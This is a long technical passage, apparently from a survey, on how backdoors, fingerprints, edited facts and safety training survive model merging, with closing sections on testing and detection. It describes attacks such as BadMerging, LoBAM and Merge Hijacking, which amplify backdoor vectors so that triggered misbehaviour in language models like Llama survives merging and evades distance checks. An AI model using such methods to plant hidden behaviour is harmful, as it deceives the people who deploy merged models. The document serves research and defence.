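These results depend on the shared text half. Many image classifiers instead have a separate output layer for each task, so an attacker would have no common representation of "stop sign" to target.

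### Isolating the backdoor in the weights

A compromised component's task vector combines the skill and the backdoor. The person merging sees only the total, but an attacker, or a researcher, can train the same component with and without the backdoor and subtract. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, call the difference a backdoor vector:

$$b = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{backdoored}} = \tau_{\text{clean}} + b .$$

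Adding increasing multiples of $b$ to a clean model raised the attack success rate sharply while accuracy stayed about the same. An attacker can therefore strengthen the backdoor without affecting the skill, but the person merging would need to know $b$ to weaken the backdoor without affecting the skill.

A backdoor vector $b$ includes ordinary variation between training runs as well as the backdoor, because two runs for the same task end with different weights even when both are clean. In these experiments, task vectors for the same task had a cosine similarity of only about 0.55. At that similarity, the difference between two vectors of equal length is nearly as long as either of them, so much of $b$ may be ordinary variation.

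Pawlak and colleagues also measured how similar backdoor vectors are to one another:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors for the same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Two BadNets vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Two BadMerging vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that attacks fitted to the same base model share a structure because they exploit the same weaknesses. The absolute numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two differences calculated from the same clean model, or the same backdoored one, would partly agree even if the attacks shared no structure. The contrast between BadMerging and BadNets is stronger evidence if the researchers calculated both in the same way.

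Because of this similarity, adding one BadMerging vector to a model made another BadMerging backdoor in it more effective. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. A BadNets vector also strengthened a BadMerging backdoor, but a BadMerging vector did not strengthen a BadNets backdoor.

Arora and colleagues had found that several different backdoors in one merge mostly weakened each other. That reassurance may not hold when two parents carry related backdoors, for example because one attacker published both. Nearly all tests of merge-resistant backdoors include a single compromised component, so they probably don't cover the worst case. (The same overlap also suggests a defense, subtracting a known backdoor vector to weaken an unknown one.)

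### One compromised model among ten

Pawlak and colleagues then tested BadMerging under harder conditions. They averaged one compromised model with nine clean models for the same task, giving each a coefficient of 0.1, and repeated this for five target classes. The last column of the table shows results for their own stronger attack, which combines several variants of one backdoor and keeps only the weight changes that agree in direction.

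| Model and dataset | BadNets | BadMerging | Combined BadMerging variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP model, CIFAR100 | 0.2% | 27.3% | 97.2% |
| Small CLIP model, ImageNet100 | 0.3% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Large CLIP model, CIFAR100 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Large CLIP model, ImageNet100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR100 | 1.1% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet100 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 100.0% |

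So merging with nine clean models can defeat BadMerging, at least in the larger model and in ConvNeXt, an image network with a different design. The small model's result on CIFAR100 varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Merging with TIES instead of averaging raised that result to 58.2% but lowered the ImageNet100 result to 67.4%.

The tasks the partners were trained on seem to matter more than the number of partners. With five clean partners and a coefficient of 0.2, BadMerging succeeded 34.9% of the time on CIFAR100 if the partners had also been trained on CIFAR100, and 99.9% of the time if they had been trained on other tasks. This fits the explanation that each clean model for the attacked task helps to repair the base model's weakness. In merges of only clean models, adding more models for the same task made the patch less effective, but adding models for other tasks did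 not.

The 27.3% conflicts with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who also merged models for a single task and reported that BadMerging stayed above 90%. The difference may come from the patch, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker fits, for such merges, to a clean model that has already learned the task, while Pawlak and colleagues describe patches fitted to the base model. It may also come from the target classes. For CIFAR100, Pawlak and colleagues used five water-dwelling mammals, such as the otter and the seal, which the model may find harder to tell apart. Neither explanation has been tested, so for now the result above 90% seems to reflect favorable conditions.

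The last column makes the ten-model average look less safe as a defense. Combining variants probably works because it discards much of the random variation between training runs and leaves the changes that the backdoor needs. A control that kept the same number of changes, chosen at random, reached a rate of only 35.9% on CIFAR100 with the small model. But changes that agree also add up to larger totals, so part of the gain over this control may come from size.

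The technique doesn't need a weakness in the base model. It raised the success rate of the BadNets attack from less than 1% to 100% in averages of six models for the same task, and lowered accuracy by about half a point.

### Amplified backdoors

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can adjust all of a model's weights. Many people train only an adapter because it takes less compute. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, found that training only an adapter made the attack much weaker. In a six-task merge of large CLIP models, BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59% with adapters of different sizes. Against another contributor's task, it fell from 98.3% to between 30% and 42%.

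Adapter training changes the weights very little. The compromised model lay 129 units from the base after full fine-tuning, but only 4 to 8 units after adapter training. (The unit is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of weights.)

LoBAM compensates for the scaling down that happens in a merge by enlarging the backdoor vector before the attacker publishes the component. If the merge scales the component to a fifth, a backdoor vector enlarged fivefold returns to its original size. Enlarging the whole component instead made the success rate fall below 1%.

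Yin and colleagues tested three groups of six tasks under four merging methods. The ranges below cover the three groups, with the backdoor aimed at the attacker's own task:

| Merging method | BadMerging with an adapter | LoBAM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 52–58% | 96–99% |
| Task arithmetic | 40–57% | 99% |
| TIES | 40–66% | 98–100% |
| AdaMerging | 10–36% | 74–86% |

Results against other contributors' tasks were similar, at 95% or more under the first three methods and 71% to 90% under AdaMerging. When eight models were merged, LoBAM still succeeded at least 92% of the time.

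AdaMerging was the only method that limited the LoBAM attack, but the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time when the clean contributors also used adapters or when everyone used a smaller CLIP model.

Amplification moves a backdoored component away from the base, which could expose it to a check on distance. Clean components with full fine-tuning were about 62 units from the base, while amplified components were 35 to 158 units away, depending on the degree of amplification. The check would therefore catch only an attacker who amplified more than necessary, since the success rate had already levelled off at the lower end of that range. It could be more useful in a merge of only adapters. If clean adapters stay as close to the base as the unamplified backdoored ones did, even the least amplified component would be several times farther away than the rest.

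People can also publish a task vector without the complete model. Pawlak and colleagues cite BadTV, a 2025 attack by Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, as showing that a third party's task vector can carry hidden behavior into a merged model even if the attacker has no access to the training data. The merging arithmetic is the same as with a complete model, because the vector already contains the backdoor.

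### Language models

All the results so far in this section come from image classifiers, where the attacker can compute a patch that fools the base model. It is less obvious that this approach would work on text. Zhang and colleagues suggested that it would but did not test it.

In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked merges of language models without looking for a weakness in the base model. To help the backdoor survive merging, they derived its vector from several unrelated text tasks, so that the behavior doesn't depend on any one of them, and then enlarged the vector to withstand dilution.

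The researchers merged three components. The compromised one identified whether two sentences mean the same thing. Of the two clean ones, one identified whether a sentence answers a question, and the other whether a tweet is hateful. They used four merging methods, including Model Breadcrumbs, which drops both the largest and the smallest changes in each task vector, and DELLA, a version of DARE that is more likely to drop small changes than large ones. An attack succeeded if the model replied to a triggered input with a fixed word unrelated to the task.

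| Merging method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 92–93% | 89–90% | 89–90% |
| DARE | 94–95% | 96% | 93–94% |
| DELLA | 95–97% | 94–96% | 94% |

The ranges cover the three tasks. The backdoor worked about as well on the clean contributors' tasks as on the attacker's own. An ordinary backdoor worked on every triggered input before the merge, but its success rate fell to 0% in all twelve combinations.

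The Model Breadcrumbs results for Qwen and Mistral are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which may be a copying mistake. DARE dropped only 20% of the changes, much less than the 90% that its inventors showed was possible, so this was a mild test of it.

Yuan and colleagues also report that BadMerging scored 0% on all three language models. However, they left out the step that fits the trigger to the base model, and their version didn't work even before merging, so the result doesn't show how well the full attack would work. LoBAM reached 100%, but only with so much amplification that the compromised component was useless for its advertised task. The Llama and Mistral components got every question wrong, and the Qwen component answered only 17.8% correctly. Anyone who tested one of these components before merging it would have rejected it.

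Merge Hijacking avoided this problem. Its component scored 80.8% on the advertised task, the same as a clean one. In the Llama merge made with task arithmetic, accuracy on that task was 3.4 points lower than in a clean merge, and accuracy on the other tasks was at most a point lower. Few people would notice the difference, because they would have no clean merge to compare with.

The attack failed under some conditions. It needs a minimum share of the merge, although a coefficient of 0.2 was enough for a high success rate. At lower coefficients the backdoor faded, but the component's performance on its own task also fell close to chance, so the user would gain nothing by including it. Success ranged from about 54% to 100% depending on the kind of trigger. Too much amplification damaged the merged model, lowering accuracy on the three tasks by 9 to 15 points at the highest level tested. Without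 any amplification, the backdoor failed completely on the attacker's task, yet its reported success rate on the other two tasks was 100%. The researchers don't explain that difference, which is hard to reconcile with their account of why amplification is necessary.

Adding more components did not stop the attack. With anything from two to six tasks in the merge, the success rate stayed at 100%.

The test closest to ordinary practice used models that other people had published. Yuan and colleagues merged a compromised version of Llama 3.1 8B with two math models from Hugging Face, one of them NVIDIA's OpenMath2. The backdoor worked on 81.2% of triggered sentence pairs and 76.8% of triggered math problems. Accuracy on ordinary math problems was 75.2%, versus 74.8% for a clean merge. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues merged a compromised math model with a published coding model. The backdoor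 worked on 97.4% of the math problems and 93.0% of the programming problems.

The rates with published models are lower than in the controlled merges but still high enough to be useful to an attacker. The merge favored the attack in one respect, because all three models shared a base model that the attacker knew. In practice an attacker would usually know the base model, since only a few are popular.

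Producing a fixed word is easy for a backdoor. When the researchers made the backdoor reverse the model's answer instead, the success rate in the Llama merge was still about 96%, but reversing a yes-or-no judgment is simple too. The success rate fell as the fixed output got longer, because the merged model tended to stop early. For a backdoor that writes subtly insecure code to survive, the merge would have to preserve much more behavior than any of these tests required.

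## Edited facts, fingerprints and weakened safety training after a merge

People also add behaviors to models for legitimate reasons. Developers correct outdated facts, owners add secret prompts and responses to prove a model is theirs, and companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A merge scales these changes down as it does a backdoor. Their makers usually want them to last, so several groups have measured how much remains at different merge coefficients.

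### What averaging does to an edited fact

A language model's feed-forward layers work somewhat like a lookup table. A large matrix $W$ turns a representation of the current subject, called a key and written $k$, into a value $Wk$ that influences the next words. For a question about the capital of Australia, the value favors "Canberra". Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME and MEMIT find the layers where this happens and calculate a change to $W$ that produces a different value, such as one favoring "Sydney". ROME changes a single layer, and MEMIT spreads many edits over several.

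For a group of edits, MEMIT's change to a layer has the form

$$\Delta = R K^\top \big(K K^\top + \mu C\big)^{-1} .$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of the facts to be edited, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the new values and the current ones. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and a larger $\mu$ limits changes to other facts more strongly.

Suppose that an edit produces exactly the new value $v$, and that a merge multiplies the edit by a coefficient $\lambda$ without changing anything else in the model. The layer's output for the edited fact is then

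$$(W+\lambda\Delta)k = Wk + \lambda\,(v - Wk) .$$

At a coefficient of 0.3, the output moves 30% of the way from the old value to the new one. As with a backdoor, the answer changes only if this shift makes "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra".

Concentrating a change in a few layers doesn't protect it from averaging, which scales all the weights equally. It might help under TIES if the other merged models changed those layers less.

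### Edits merged with the unedited model

A long series of edits tends to make a model worse at everything else. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) merged the edited model with the original to recover some of the lost ability. They made the edits by fine-tuning the feed-forward part of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights, rather than by using ROME or MEMIT.

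| Kind of edit | Successful edits before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer facts (ZsRE) | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Recent facts | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Biographies | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Counterfactual statements | 99.1% | 84.0% |

Fu and colleagues describe the loss as around 5%, but it was about 3 points on three of the datasets and 15 on the fourth. The fourth is the most relevant to a malicious edit because it contains counterfactual edits, which teach a model something false. These edits may be more fragile because the original model already has a strong, correct answer, whereas it often has no firm answer about a recent event.

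The edits also worked on reworded questions. On ZsRE, the model gave the new answer to 93.3% of these before merging and to 91.6% afterwards.

These figures warrant some caution. The best setting was a "scaling ratio" of about 0.8, and the paper doesn't make clear whether that was the edited model's share. If it was, the high survival rates are unsurprising. The merged model's ZsRE results also match, to two decimal places, results listed elsewhere in the paper for one particular length of training, so the 3-point drop may partly reflect different training. The benefit of merging also varies between tables. The score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, rises from 79.0 to 79.4 in one table and from 41.6 to 68.4 in another.

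### Edits from ten contributors

In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) studied how organizations such as hospitals could correct a shared model without showing each other their corrections. They divided 5,000 edits among ten simulated contributors, each of which edited its own copy of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. They then merged the ten sets of changes in several ways.

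The contributors used AlphaEdit, an editing method with an additional safeguard. It finds the directions that the keys of ordinary text hardly use and confines each edit to them. Ideally, the edit does not affect the protected knowledge.

| How the edits were combined | Successful edits | Nearby facts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 facts edited in one copy | 97.1% | 64.4% |
| Plain average, coefficient 0.1 each | 31.2% | 77.2% |
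| Coefficient 0.5 each | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Coefficient 1 each | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| CollabEdit, an earlier merging method | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% |

Plain averaging removed most of the edits. The remaining 31% probably overstates how many survived, because this benchmark usually counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which an unedited model sometimes does too.

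Larger coefficients didn't solve the problem. At a coefficient of 1, which adds every edit at full size, only about half of the edits worked. Each contributor had calculated its changes without accounting for the other nine, so adding all ten overshot wherever the changes pointed in similar directions. When a test compares only two answers, a model that chooses between them almost at random should score close to 50% on both measures.

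CollabEdit did better by giving each contributor a matrix instead of a single number as its coefficient:

$$M_i = C_i\Big(\sum_j C_j\Big)^{-1}, \qquad C_i = K_i K_i^\top .$$

This has the same form as RegMean, with the keys of the edited facts in place of training inputs. But weighting a change by a matrix, rather than by a single number, can point it in a direction the contributor had avoided, so edits that are harmless separately can disturb other facts once merged.

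Take a layer with two input signals. General knowledge uses only the first, so two editors, A and B, change only the layer's response to the second. A's change is (0, 1) and B's is (0, 3). Multiplying these by any ordinary coefficient leaves the zeros at zero. Suppose, though, that the coefficients are

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.2\\-0.2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

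A's change becomes (0.2, 0.5) and B's becomes (−0.6, 1.5), which add up to (−0.4, 2.0). The merged layer responds differently to the first signal, although neither editor had changed that response. The two errors would have cancelled if A and B had made identical changes, but separate contributors have no reason to do so.

In the experiment with ten contributors, about 14% of the merged change, measured by its length, lay outside the permitted directions. The share of nearby facts left unchanged was 4.2 points lower than when all the edits were made in one copy. For the same 5,000 edits, CollabEdit's success rate fell as the number of contributors grew, from 93.8% with two to 87.3% with five and 79.7% with ten. On a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, merging ten sets of edits this way lowered edit success by 4.8 points and the share of nearby facts left unchanged by 1.5 points.

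CollabEdit works well with MEMIT, the editing method it suits. Merging the edits scored 90.75%, against 90.80% for making them all in one copy. Sugawara and Okada repaired the AlphaEdit merge by deriving matrices to suit AlphaEdit. Their method needs an extra file of statistics from each contributor, about 819 megabytes for GPT-2 XL. A model downloaded from the internet wouldn't normally include this file.

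Both studies used honest edits that the researchers wanted to preserve. Fu and colleagues merged only with the unedited original, and Sugawara and Okada merged only edited copies. Neither study tested how well a false fact survives the sort of merge that people make from downloaded models, such as one with an unrelated math model. Thousands of other edits wouldn't interfere with a single false fact, so it might survive averaging more often than the 31% suggests. The person planting it could also make the change larger than necessary, as attackers do with merge-resistant backdoors.

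### How long fingerprints last

A fingerprint is technically a backdoor. A model's owner trains the model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same response. (In modelDNA, "fingerprint" means a record of a model's existing weights.) Owners worry that someone will merge their model into another to hide its origin, so fingerprint tests often cover a range of merge coefficients.

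Three of these tests combined a fingerprinted model with one other model in a weighted average:

- Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, used an existing method called Instructional Fingerprint in the chat version of Llama 2 7B and merged it with WizardMath, a math model.
- Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, designed triggers that combine a writing style with a particular choice of words, and tested them in three models.
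- Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 1,024 separate fingerprints of a type they call Perinucleus in Llama 3.1 8B and merged it with the model's instruction-following version.

The table shows the share of secret prompts that still produced the owner's response.

| Fingerprinted model's share | Instructional Fingerprint, Llama 2 | DNF, Mistral | DNF, Llama 3 | DNF, Falcon 3 | Perinucleus, Llama 3.1 |
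|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 86.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 97% | 87% | 95% | 61.1% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 66% | 1% | 77% | – |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | – |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

The first column is based on only eight prompts, so 75% means six of them, but it shows the same pattern as the next three. In all four, the fingerprint works well at a share of 0.5 and hardly at all at 0.3, as expected if a behavior needs a minimum strength to change the model's answer. In Llama 3, the rate fell from 87% at a share of 0.5 to 1% at 0.4.

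Perinucleus fingerprints disappear more gradually, probably because there are 1,024 of them, each with its own response and minimum strength. The other two methods train a model to give one response to all of its secret prompts.

Nasery and colleagues also merged their fingerprinted model with the unfingerprinted base. When the two models were weighted equally, 74.1% of the fingerprints survived, compared with 61.1% in the merge with the instruction-following version. Merging with the base only dilutes the fingerprints, so the 13-point difference is a fair estimate of the interference from the instruction-following model's training. SLERP gave almost the same survival rates as averaging, 74.4% with the base and 61.2% with the instruction-following version.

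### TIES preserves more of a fingerprint

Cong and colleagues conclude that fingerprints survive merging, reporting a success rate of 100% in every high-quality merge. They counted a merge as high-quality if it kept at least 70% of both the chat model's refusal rate on forbidden questions and WizardMath's accuracy. At shares from 0.1 to 0.8, only merges made with TIES, alone or after DARE, met that standard. The 100% result is therefore little evidence that fingerprints survive weighted averaging, which removed the fingerprint at shares of 0.3 or less.

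TIES preserved the fingerprint far better. The fingerprint worked on all eight prompts at a share of 0.3 and on four of them at 0.1. Xu and colleagues also found that TIES preserved more, but how much more depended on the model. At a share of 0.2, DNF worked on 22% of prompts in Mistral, 62% in Llama 3 and 100% in Falcon 3 after a TIES merge, but on none in any of the three after a weighted average.

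In the earlier tests of ordinary backdoors, TIES usually left no more of the backdoor than the simpler methods did. The scaling to 0.3 that Zhang and colleagues applied may explain the difference. Without that scaling, someone who uses TIES and lowers a suspicious component's share to 0.1 may dilute it much less than they expect, because TIES still adds unopposed changes at full size.

### Fingerprints designed for merging

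In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) built a fingerprint to survive merging. They computed a prompt that made the desired response more likely even before training, then trained the fingerprint to work in a simulated merge where the owner's model contributes only a small part of its task vector.

A WizardMath model with this fingerprint still gave the owner's response after a merge in which its share was only 10%. In another test, the researchers merged three models, two of which carried different fingerprints. Both fingerprints worked at least 93% of the time, even for a model whose share was 10%. In contrast, the different backdoors in Arora and colleagues' five text classifiers mostly weakened each other. Merging several compromised models evidently doesn't cancel out their behaviors when each behavior is strong enough to survive on its own.

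The fingerprint also survived as the researchers added more models in equal shares, up to seven in total, except that under TIES it disappeared when Swallow-7B joined the merge. Swallow's developers had continued Llama 2's pre-training to improve its Japanese, which probably changed the weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. These changes may have outweighed the fingerprint's when TIES chose the sign of each weight change. Thus TIES can preserve a planted behavior almost completely or erase it, depending on the other models in the merge.

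Yamabe and colleagues found that older fingerprints survive merging less well than Cong and colleagues reported. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, Instructional Fingerprint nearly disappeared at shares of 50% or less. In an equal merge it worked about 6% of the time, compared with 75% in the table above. They had planted it in WizardMath instead of the chat model, and they counted a response only if it began with the exact phrase, whereas Cong and colleagues accepted the phrase anywhere. Reducing the randomness in the model's output raised the rate only to 9%, so randomness doesn't explain the gap. A result for a fingerprint or backdoor in one model therefore isn't a safe guide to how it will behave in another.

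### Why rare triggers last longer than natural ones

Some fingerprints use strange strings as triggers, and others use ordinary questions. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a trigger with high perplexity is unusual. Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of fingerprint in Mistral, including HashChain, which pairs each natural question in a set with a different response. They also trained each fingerprinted model further on two datasets of ordinary instructions and conversations.

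| Fingerprint | Perplexity of its triggers | Success after further training on the two datasets | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprint | 410 | 100%, 100% | Lasts well |
| DNF, literary style | 104 | 76%, 89% | As well or better in some merges |
| HashChain | 38 | 0%, 0% | Mostly gone at equal shares |
| DNF, program code | 13 | 34%, 98% | Slightly worse than Instructional Fingerprint |

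Their explanation is that the response to a rare string has little connection with the rest of the model's behavior. The other components in a merge have all learned from ordinary text, so if the trigger is an ordinary question, they push the model toward an ordinary answer that competes with the planted response. They have learned nothing about a meaningless string, so the planted response has no strong competitor there, even after dilution.

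Nasery and colleagues found support for this when they trained fingerprinted models further, but they didn't test it in merges. Fingerprints with random strings as prompts lasted better than those with English sentences as prompts when both had random responses. Training on math problems also erased fewer Perinucleus fingerprints than training on general instructions, which the researchers attribute to the math prompts being less like the fingerprint prompts.

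Trigger rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the program-code version of DNF has the most natural triggers in the table and still outlasted HashChain. This version trains the model to give one response to a whole class of inputs, which may be easier to preserve than the many unrelated pairs HashChain requires it to memorize.

The choice of response also affects whether a fingerprint survives. Perinucleus fingerprints pair ordinary English prompts with responses that were plausible but unlikely for the original model. After further training, 77% of these fingerprints remained, compared with 8.9% of those that paired English prompts with random responses. A planted behavior may last longer if it departs only slightly from what the model would have done anyway. This makes backdoors harder to find, since neither the trigger nor the response has to look strange.

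### Watermarks in the weights and in the text

A watermark in a model's weights can be much more fragile than a fingerprint. People often compress a model by rounding its weights to coarse whole numbers. Cong and colleagues tested a watermark made of changes too small to affect the rounded values, so the compressed model behaves normally, while the full-precision model produces only a sentence announcing the watermark.

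Weighted averaging with WizardMath easily destroyed the watermark. It never appeared when the watermarked model's share was 0.6 or less, and it appeared in only 2.5% of tests at 0.7 and 43.5% at 0.8. Changes that have to stay within a rounding step are unlikely to survive when another model moves the same weights farther than that.

Combining DARE with TIES had the opposite effect. The watermark appeared in 97% of tests at a share of 0.4, but the merged model solved only 14% of the math problems, a failure any user would have noticed at once. DARE enlarges the changes it keeps, and the enlarged watermark appeared even when the researchers compressed the model.

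Text watermarks, which let someone recognize a passage as machine-written, usually come from the software that runs the model, which follows a secret rule when it picks each word. The rule doesn't depend on the weights, so merging can't remove the watermark. But whoever runs the merged model also chooses the software and can leave the rule out, so this kind of watermark can't be used to reliably identify which models went into a merge.

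### Safety training can also fade

Chat models refuse many dangerous requests because their developers trained them to. That training is part of the task vector, so a merge dilutes it too. The merged model can therefore become less safe even if nobody planted anything harmful, and its unsafe behavior doesn't need a trigger.

Before adding fingerprints, Cong and colleagues merged the chat version of Llama 2 with WizardMath and tested the merged models on 50 questions that a safe model should refuse. On its own, the chat model refused 78% of them, WizardMath 22% and the Llama 2 base model 4%.

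| Chat model's share | Refusals, weighted average | Refusals, TIES | Correct math answers, weighted average | Correct math answers, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 60% | 46% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 72% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 74% | 36% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 74% | 28% | 42% |

With weighted averaging at equal shares, the merged model's refusal rate on the questions was 20 percentage points lower than the chat model's. Someone who gave the chat model a share of 0.3 to favor math skill would have lost most of its refusals. They could not have detected this from their benchmark score, which would have been near WizardMath's own 52%.

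TIES kept more of the refusals at low shares, as it did with fingerprints. This retention is risky when a component has a backdoor, but it can be useful when you want to keep the behavior.

The tests are small and the measure of refusal is crude. With 50 questions, a true rate of 58% could easily give a result anywhere from 45% to 70%, so the difference between 58% and 72% at equal shares might be chance. The difference between 12% and 60% at a share of 0.1 is too large to be chance. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any expression from a list that included "I cannot", "illegal" and even "Hello!". An answer that called a request illegal and then helped anyway would have counted as a refusal.

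The fingerprinted chat model gave a more worrying result. On its own it refused 74% of the questions, only 4 points fewer than the original. But when it was averaged equally with WizardMath, the merged model refused just 28%, compared with 58% for the merge without a fingerprint. The 30-point gap is probably an extreme value, because the gap was smaller at the other shares, but the fingerprinted version refused less often at every share from 0.2 to 0.8. A little extra training may have made the chat model's safety behavior less robust without changing its own score much. If so, testing the components separately can miss a weakness that appears only after the merge.

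## Testing a merged model for inherited behavior

An ordinary backdoor is easiest to find in the component that carries it, before a merge has weakened it. In one merge by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate of the BadNets backdoor fell from 100% to 5%. A tester who knew the trigger patch would need only one picture to see the backdoor work in the component, but would need 59 in the merged model for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Some problems appear only after merging, so the merged model also needs testing.

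### What to compare

A thorough test has four steps:

1. Test each component separately.
2. Test the merged model with the same prompts.
3. Give those prompts to the base model and to a merge that leaves out the component under suspicion.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever the recipe changes.

Suppose someone has merged a math model, a coding model and a role-play model, and suspects that a certain phrase is a trigger. They run 200 prompts through each model, with and without the phrase, and count the bad responses. These figures are invented:

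| Model | Bad responses with the phrase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 1% |
| Math model | 3% | 1% |
| Coding model | 2% | 1% |
| Role-play model | 96% | 2% |
| Merge of all three | 41% | 1% |
| Merge without the role-play model | 3% | 1% |

The role-play model has a backdoor, since it hardly ever misbehaves without the trigger phrase. The merged model inherited part of it, and leaving the role-play model out of the merge removes 38 of the 41 points. If the base model had also scored 40%, the weakness would probably come from pre-training, and dropping a component might not help. If every component had scored about 2% and the merged model 41%, merging them would be the cause.

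Leaving a suspect model out of a merge can also change how much the other models contribute. In a plain average of three models, dropping one raises the coefficients of the other two from a third to a half, which strengthens any backdoor they carry. Replacing the suspect with the base model avoids this, because the base model's task vector is zero. TIES is harder to test this way because removing one component can change which sign wins for many weights, so the difference between the two merges may include more than the suspect's contribution.

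Comparing merges with and without a suspect component can also fail to show that the component is compromised. The BadMerging patch works almost as well when the merge leaves out the compromised component, and only replacing it with a clean component for the same task largely fixes the weakness. A tester who can find a clean replacement should therefore test a merge that uses it as well.

The fourth step is necessary because small changes to a recipe can have large effects. One of the earlier fingerprints almost vanished when its share fell from 0.5 to 0.4, so a test at 0.4 would have missed a behavior that returned at 0.5. Compression is also a change, since a planted behavior may appear only at full precision or only in the compressed version. Keeping a copy of the exact files tested also makes sense, because a publisher can replace a model's weights without changing its name.

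Some hosting sites already scan uploaded files, but often for malware rather than backdoors. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanning deals with malicious code that runs when someone loads a model. A file without malware can still contain a backdoor that the model learned in training.

### When the trigger is known

A tester who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate and subtract the clean model's rate on the same prompts. The ideal clean model is a merge made with the same recipe from components known to be clean. Few testers have one, so most have to use the merge without the suspect component, which has the weakness just described.

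The test needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the merged model misbehaves on 30 of 100 triggered prompts and the clean one on 20, the difference is 10 points, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so there may be no backdoor. With 1,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation for the difference.

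An approximate trigger may be enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random selections from a trigger of five tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. None of these was a merged model, and a backdoor weakened by merging might well need more of its trigger.

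### When nobody knows the trigger

Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for testing with the trigger. BadMerging hardly changed the accuracy of merged image models, and backdoors in language models generally have little effect on accuracy either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and trained a clean counterpart for each configuration. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models' accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'.

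Scores on TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, changed by up to 10%. They fell in models with a backdoor that switched off refusals and rose in models with a backdoor that made answers negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores for signs of tampering. But they could compare each model with a clean version trained on otherwise identical data, which someone who downloads a model can't do. Benign fine-tuning can also shift the score, so an unusual result is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of tampering.

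Testing with a large number of prompts gives a firmer result, though a narrow one. Suppose that a merged model gives no bad response to 300 different prompts. If its true rate of bad responses were 1%, the chance of this happening would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049 ,$$

or just under 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after $n$ prompts without a bad response is $3/n$, so 100 prompts give a limit of about 3% and 1,000 prompts about 0.3%. A single bad response among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Putting ten prompts to the model thirty times each doesn't count as 300 prompts, because it tests only ten situations.

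An upper limit on a merged model's rate of bad responses, estimated from test prompts, applies only to prompts like those tested. If one user prompt in a million contains the trigger and the backdoor always works, the backdoor causes one bad response per million prompts. A tester could then correctly report a rate below 1% without detecting the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers.

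Behaviors without a trigger are easier to test. A tester can directly measure how much of a chat model's safety training has survived by asking it a sample of forbidden questions. To find edited facts, a tester can ask both the merged model and the base model a large set of factual questions and check the answers that differ. This finds only edits that the questions cover.

### Detectors for image classifiers

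Backdoor detectors try to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. For each class in an image classifier, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for a small patch that makes the model assign pictures to that class. In a backdoored model, the attacker's target class should need an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse uses an anomaly index to measure how far the most unusual class is from the rest, and treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

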